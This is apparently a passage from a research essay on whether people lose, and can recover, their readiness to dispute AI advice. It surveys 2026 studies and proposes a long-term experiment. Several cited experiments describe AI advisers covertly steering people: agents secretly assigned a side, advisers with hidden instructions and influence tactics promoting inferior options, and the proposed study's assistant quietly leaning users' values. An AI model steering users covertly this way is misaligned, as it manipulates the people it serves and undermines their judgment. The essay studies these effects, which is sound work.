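Two of Anthropic's rivals had already spoken against handing control to AI, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

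Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes AI that governs society but thinks AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, is desirable in many cases. Society, he wrote, should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

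Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. But he thinks that none of the companies has a workable alternative to a handover, and that the only one he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

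The argument from self-driving cars applies Raz's test to a whole society. Amodei accepts the argument for many tasks but not for government, much as Raz excludes matters that people should decide for themselves even if they decide less well. Rivals who call for human control also seem to mean control of formal decisions.

Birch could satisfy everyone in this dispute. It has an elected council and no AI in office, and residents make every decision about their parents themselves after asking for advice. In July 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), Altman described something closer to Birch, a society that has to rely on AI it can't really understand and that could "veer off" in a strange direction without anyone meaning harm.

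### When outside correction would be enough

An outside corrector would need a way to find errors without waiting for complaints, such as the county inspectors' interviews. It would also have to work quickly. Edelman and colleagues observe that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

The corrector's mistakes must also differ from the assistant's. If the inspectors used the same assistant to write their questions and summarise the answers, they would tend to miss whatever it missed. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her subject is the pace of AI development, but a similar body could examine what AI advice does to people's values. If 5% of Birch's residents still disputed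 the assistant, a random panel of 100 residents would include about five of them on average, and almost certainly at least one. The other 95 or so would be inclined to ask the assistant, so the panel would need either a devil's advocate or rules that gave the dissenters a real hearing.

A corrector who finds an error needs the power to change the assistant's advice or to persuade people directly. This is the easy part in Birch, because people there accept almost anything from a source they trust. For the same reason, somebody has to be able to contest the corrector. Otherwise the inspectors would have the same unchecked power over Birch's values as the company, and nobody would notice if they abused it or made mistakes.

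The people who contest the corrector needn't live in Birch. Premise 1, that people reliably correct a bad change only if enough of them are disposed to contest it, is too strong if "people" means the residents of each town. A few people in Alder with good information and real influence over the inspectors might be enough for both towns. The later-correction claim would then be false of Birch. The self-entrenchment claim could still be true, unless the inspectors treated Birch's deference as one of the changes to examine and tried to revive its residents' readiness to object.

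This becomes harder as more towns become like Birch. Inspectors from Alder can help one deferential town, or perhaps fifty. If Alder also stops disputing the assistant, the county will have to recruit inspectors from people who think it isn't their place to question the assistant's conclusions.

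## What studies show about contesting AI and whether it recovers

Most studies of how often people dispute an AI last no more than two hours, and researchers have to infer a disposition from a few choices. The experiments mainly cover the first two steps of correction, noticing a change and judging it bad. Evidence on the later steps, acting and being heard, comes mostly from records of real conversations and from public disputes.

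### Analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, a task with no single right answer. Participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it.

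Along the way, participants faced four decisions on which competent analysts could differ (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). They had to decide whether to measure productivity per hectare or per unit of operating cost, whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more, which method of comparison to use, and which farms to include. For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and participants didn't know its side had been assigned.

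Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), KIberblick's German report on the study. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

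Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, but when they explained them afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. In Birch, families could similarly notice that they visit less often without connecting this to the assistant, and then they would have no one to complain to.

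However, omitting the agent is weaker evidence of unawareness than it seems, because people explaining a statistical choice normally give the reasons for it without saying which colleague suggested them.

It's also unclear how much of the 86% was deference, because Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. An analyst convinced by a good argument for measuring yield per hectare hasn't let anyone else's judgment replace her own. Participants also had little reason to object, since both options were defensible, so a person fully disposed to contest AI could still have followed the agent every time.

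Two further figures from KIberblick suggest that some participants did just go along with the agent. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. On 77%, the agent stated its view before they had stated one. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for the first number mentioned in a discussion to pull later estimates towards it.

The study has several limits. The agent was instructed to argue for one side, which assistants normally aren't. The study used only one task, with synthetic data. Participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. But an agent without instructions also had consistent preferences, picking the same five options in 91% of runs. If a thousand analysts used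 it, their reports would agree far more than a thousand independent judgments would.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures that favour the agent. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses people did without AI and 6% of those done with the agent, and the median times were 90 and 65 minutes. This comparison was not randomised. All 50 people in the trial had the agent, and the coin flips assigned only its preferences, so the people who worked without it may have differed in skill or effort. But even if the true difference is half as large, few managers would take the agent away to protect their analysts' independence.

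### Advice with a hidden aim

In the trial with analysts, neither option was worse than the other, but an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, gave some participants advice they had reason to contest. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 participants rated their options before and after consulting one of three AI advisers. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and the third had the same instruction plus a set of established influence tactics.

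Some decisions were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker. Others were emotional, such as how to respond to a fight with a close friend, where the inferior options included avoiding the friend and blaming oneself. The advisers with a hidden aim made the odds that people preferred an inferior option about five to eight times as high. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in the financial cases and 20 in the emotional ones.

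Most participants still called these advisers helpful. For money matters, 87% said so of one and 79% of the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser, so a few people seem to have sensed that something was wrong. For emotional matters, the figures were 86.5% and 76%, compared with 87% for the neutral adviser, so at least one adviser with a hidden aim could hardly be told apart from an honest one by how helpful people found it. Advice about parents, Birch's subject, is more like advice about friends than advice about fitness trackers, so people may be harder to steer on it but also less likely to notice when they are being steered.

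The researchers designed the inferior options to have defects that participants could have caught. One of the products, for example, didn't exist. The drift in Birch came from answers without such defects.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Before disputing an AI's answer, a person has to treat the question as still open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that measured this by counting how often people declined to answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and could always leave an answer blank or say they didn't know.

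The researchers chose visual details so minor that text on the internet rarely mentions them, and the language model they used almost always got them wrong. In the first four experiments, participants with AI access could choose whether to consult it on each question. In the last, its answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

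| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right and people without it got 27.5%. In experiment 2, the only one that asked about confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without it. Since people with AI answered more questions but gave fewer correct answers, some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

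Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was bad. But participants didn't know that. People who have been getting good answers about films from AI for years have some reason to expect another, and the first two experiments had no penalty for a wrong answer. The results show that people don't hold back when an AI gives them an answer, but not that they would go on trusting an AI they knew to be unreliable.

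With 10 cents to win or lose, answering pays on average only if the chance of being right is above one half. In experiment 2, paid participants without AI had an average confidence of 38 but declined only 21% of the questions, so people answer too readily even without AI. Paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 74, which would justify answering, so their mistake was in judging how much they knew. This corresponds to the second step of correction, where many people in Birch let the assistant settle their unease.

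All the questions were about films, and the AI was almost always wrong. The researchers haven't tested whether people also stop declining when the AI is usually right, which is the normal situation and the one in Birch.

### Following wrong answers to puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, where someone deliberately hands a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and stays in charge. Across three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 participants worked on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

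Participants could consult an AI assistant on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Across all the studies, people who received a wrong answer from the AI followed it in 73.2% of cases, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

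These percentages cover only the puzzles where people chose to ask the AI. In the first experiment, they asked on 52.8% of the puzzles where the AI would be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the assistant once or not at all.

The rate of following also overstates deference, because the AI's wrong answer was the one people were likely to think of anyway. A participant who had already settled on 10 cents, and then read the same answer from the AI, would count as surrendering. The effect on accuracy is a better guide. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With AI, they solved 71.0% of those where it was right and 31.5% of those where it was wrong. Its errors lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which is substantial but much less than a four-in-five rate of following suggests.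 Access to the AI also raised people's confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

The puzzles test ability as well as readiness to object. The 7.1% who rejected a wrong answer without finding the right one were ready to object but couldn't solve the puzzle. Ruth, who has the ability but isn't ready to object, would look the same in these data as someone who can't do the puzzle. Both traits seem to matter, since Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and that those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

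In the trial with analysts, by contrast, neither trust in AI nor experience reliably changed how far people followed the agent, according to IT之家. With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a difference. It is also possible that skill protects people only when they can check the answer, as they can with puzzles but not with matters of judgment.

### Approval now, regret later

The experiments use artificial tasks, but *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The researchers used a tool that protects users' privacy to find conversations that could disempower people. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, which include most of what people in Birch ask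 about their parents.

Some users came close to Birch's attitude. They asked the assistant for permission to make basic decisions and wrote things like "you know better than me". A few addressed it as their master or owner, though some of them may have been playing a role. *Who's in Charge?* treats such deference as a condition that makes harm more likely, but not as harmful in itself, because adults sometimes choose to give another person authority over them.

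In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of approving ratings than average. But some people who had sent messages that the AI wrote for them came back and expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

These users completed the first two steps of correction by themselves, noticing what they had done and judging it bad. The ratings affect the last step, being heard. Unlike Tom in Alder, these users reach the company easily, but the ratings it receives are the opposite of what they later think. A user approves of the script for a difficult message when she gets it, and regrets it a week later. The company receives her approval as a rating, but her regret may appear only in the text of a later conversation, or nowhere. Developers still use such feedback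 in training, so it could teach an assistant to write more of these scripts.

The researchers also consider the kinder possibility that the ratings reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, some of these users might still approve on reflection. We can't tell how many, since most people who regret a message presumably don't tell the assistant.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers aren't sure why. People's trust in AI may have grown, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The rise is not evidence that any one person became more deferential.

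### Money, feedback and visible mistakes

In two of the studies, a small reward immediately brought back some of people's disputes with the AI. That shouldn't happen if they had stopped disputing it because they had lost the disposition to do so.

In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment 3, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and payment raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. In experiment 4, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, payment raised that share from 7% to 14%. Payment also made people more willing to say they didn't know, by similar amounts with and without AI, although the researchers had predicted a smaller effect with AI. They conclude that people can use their own judgment when they have a motive to, and that AI changes their willingness to do so rather than their ability.

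In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92.2% of the time instead of 87.6%. So they were better at judging when to object, rather than simply contrary like the teenager in Alder.

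Both results count against the self-entrenchment claim, since very modest outside help restored some contesting within minutes. But the recovery was only partial. In experiment 3, paid participants with AI declined 8% of the film questions, while those without AI declined 41%. Participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment still followed more than half of the wrong answers despite the feedback and the money. Neither study followed people after the payments stopped. The participants also hadn't spent ten years deferring, and an hour's inattention is easier to reverse than a settled view that objecting isn't one's place. People in Birch also aren't paid to spot mistakes about a father's care.

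Visible mistakes might also restore people's disposition to contest AI, at no cost. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 paper by the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people often use an algorithm less after they see it make an error. This effect, called *algorithm aversion*, would be a natural source of the restoration from outside described in the earlier model, because every assistant eventually makes mistakes. A town that had stopped arguing with its assistant might start again after one embarrassing error.

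More recent evidence suggests that this reaction is less dependable. Shaw and Nave also cite 2019 work by Logg, Minson and Moore, who found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's on structured tasks. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who received more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident, but they weren't told which answers were wrong. In the third, people found out, and their behaviour changed a good deal but did not return to what it would have been with no AI. So an error seems to reduce deference when people can see it, and to have little effect otherwise. Someone who got a puzzle wrong can see the right answer and be annoyed, but a family that visited too seldom is never shown its mistake in this way.

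Algorithm aversion can also go too far and become general distrust. A scandal followed by a few years of such distrust could leave people in Birch no better at correcting their values.

### Skills that fade and come back

To dispute an AI's plan, people need some of the skills required to make the plan themselves. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that such skills fade when people stop using them. Its most direct example is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. After several months of routinely using an AI that helps spot these growths, the doctors found significantly fewer of them in examinations without it.

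That study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same months, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. Margondai and colleagues call the wider evidence "convergent rather than conclusive". They also cite a study of drivers, with a three-year follow-up, in which people who relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way.

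These examples show a loss of ability. A colonoscopist who misses a growth may be as willing as ever to overrule the machine, but she has less skill to draw on in doing so. This affects the first two steps of correction, because someone who can no longer see what is wrong with a plan won't get as far as asking whether she is entitled to object.

Skills are also easier to recover than to acquire. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he relearned forgotten material faster than he had first learned it, and later research on memory confirmed this *savings effect*. Margondai and colleagues expect it to hold for skills that fade because of AI, but they worry about the delay. A pilot whose automatic controls fail has no time to practise, so being able to regain her skill in a month would help her little. Birch is in a better position, because caring for parents isn't that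 kind of emergency. If the assistant disappeared, families would probably manage badly for a while and then remember how to make decisions about care.

This supports the view that the loss is serious but temporary, provided that people practise. Ebbinghaus relearned his lists because he set out to, and the savings effect gives no reason to think that people who are content with the assistant would ever start.

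### A predicted preference for dependence

Margondai and colleagues predict that some people won't begin to take decisions back from AI. They propose that someone who keeps delegating eventually passes a *surrender threshold*, after which taking decisions back becomes hard. The signs include reluctance to stop using AI, less confidence in one's own judgment and discomfort with uncertainty. The proposed end point is *preference inversion*, where people prefer their dependence and no longer feel that they lack anything. Restoring their autonomy then becomes a cultural and political problem rather than a design problem.

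This is a theory, and its evidence comes from studies of skill and attention. None of the findings Margondai and colleagues review shows anyone going through the inversion. The threshold is an assumption, much like the tipping point in the earlier model.

Still, preference inversion is very close to the self-entrenchment claim, and it specifies a mechanism. Losing skills alone doesn't prevent recovery, because people who miss a skill can relearn it quickly, but coming to prefer dependence removes the motive to relearn. The two losses would then reinforce each other, since people out of practice find deciding unpleasant and so avoid practising. Ruth's case complicates this, because she has kept her skills and is proud of deferring anyway. Theories of autonomy differ on whether such a preference is a loss at all if she would endorse it on reflection.

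Margondai and colleagues take seriously the objection that people have always worried about new tools in this way. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later critics made similar complaints about printing and calculators, yet human abilities did not collapse. Margondai and colleagues reply that earlier tools each replaced one limited function, such as memory or arithmetic, whereas AI can replace judgment itself. Unlike calculators, AI products are also often designed to keep people using them, and an assistant may adapt to each user's habits.

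The first of these differences is the important one for Birch. A person who has forgotten long division can still decide that schools should teach it, but a person who no longer makes such decisions can't reverse the loss that way. So far, though, the evidence is that people who defer to AI on a task start judging again when they have a reason to, which we wouldn't expect if they had passed a point of no return. Testing for preference inversion would require studying people who have deferred for years.

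### Suing the companies and asking the assistant

Disputes about AI companies were growing even as experiments recorded people following AI agents and chatbots. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

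Six days later, the Center for AI Safety published an open statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

This is consistent with the experiments. The plaintiffs and signatories dispute what companies may build and how safely they build it, while participants in the experiments failed to dispute what an AI told them about a film, a puzzle or a set of farms. A woman could sign the statement, then ask an assistant whether her father needs a care home and take its answer as settled, without noticing any tension.

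So private contest could fall while public contest rises, possibly for the same reason. As people hand over more decisions to AI, the companies that make it become more powerful, which gives people more reason to sue them. The two could also rise together, since people who argue about AI in public may become warier of its advice at home. None of the studies here measured both kinds of contest in the same people.

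If people can stop contesting AI in one way while still contesting it in another, the two claims about correction are affected differently. The self-entrenchment claim fails where people still dispute their reliance on AI, because somebody will eventually ask whether people defer too much. Some people plainly do dispute it in a society where nonprofits sue to halt AI development. The later-correction claim is less affected, because a court could stop the next model and leave the present one advising every family in Birch, where the sense of duty to parents would keep weakening.

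We can't conclude much from these numbers, however, because a thousand signatories is a very small group compared with the more than a billion people who use AI, and they were already unusually interested in the subject. A few people can keep objecting after everyone else has stopped. A lawsuit, too, mainly shows that people acted, since whether they are heard depends on the court.

### An experiment on later correction

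None of these studies tracks people's readiness to dispute an AI over several years, and none tests whether people who have lost that readiness then fail to correct a change in some other value. The argument about AI needs evidence on both. The experiments measured behaviour within a session. The study of doctors lasted months and the follow-up of drivers lasted years, but both tracked skills. *Who's in Charge?* compared conversations from different months without following the same people.

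The obvious experiment would make some people defer to AI and then check whether they recover. This is ethically problematic because, if the self-entrenchment claim being tested is true, the experiment would do participants lasting harm, and researchers couldn't know beforehand that the claim is false.

Researchers could avoid this by recruiting people who already defer a great deal, say 840 heavy users of an assistant who rarely object to it, and helping some of them to stop. To separate readiness from ability, they could hide flaws in the advice these people receive and tell only some participants that there is a flaw to find. If those participants find far more flaws than the rest, this suggests that the rest could find the flaws but don't look, which is Ruth's condition.

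A random half of the participants then get three months of restoration. Their assistant asks what they think before it gives a view, and sets out the best case for each side, much as the study of analysts recommends. They also earn small rewards for catching planted mistakes and find out immediately whether they were right. The other half use the ordinary assistant.

After the rewards stop, the assistant leans for eight weeks towards spending over saving, but only with a random half of each group. Later, it leans for eight weeks towards seeing less of old friends, this time with everyone. It stays honest throughout. Participants have agreed in advance that it may lean one way on some everyday subjects, but they don't know which subjects. When the leaning ends, they all get the same kind of monthly record of what they spent and whom they saw. A year later, without any AI, they learn how the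 assistant leaned and say whether they accept how they have changed.

The main result is the share of people who still see less of their friends and reject this change on reflection. The researchers should calculate this share among everyone in each group. Restoration may affect whether people reject the change, so looking only at those who do would mean comparing different sorts of people. With 420 people in each group and 30% dropping out, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% in one group and 20% in the other.

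| Finding | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| People without restoration stay just as deferential for years | The self-entrenchment claim may be right |
| Many of them start objecting again by themselves | The self-entrenchment claim is false for people like them |
| People with restoration are more likely to correct the change about friends | The later-correction claim is right, at least for small changes |
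| Learning to spend more makes the change about friends just as hard to correct | The loss of the disposition is not special |

The design in the last row tests the asymmetry directly by comparing a change in an agency value with a change in a first-order value. The comparison is rough because there is no common scale for measuring a lost habit of saving against a lost readiness to object. Eight weeks of leaning may also produce a change that fades within days in everyone, leaving nothing to correct, so the researchers would first need a pilot study to find a topic on which the change lasts.

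A larger gap in the design is that it treats people one at a time, whereas Birch is a whole town. If people learn to argue by hearing others argue, restoring the disposition to contest AI in half the residents of a deferential street may have a large effect even if restoring it in one resident has none. To test that, researchers would have to randomise whole schools or workplaces and follow them for years. An employer that plans to introduce an assistant office by office could help by randomising the order of the offices, provided that somebody measures, before the first office gets it, how readily staff object.
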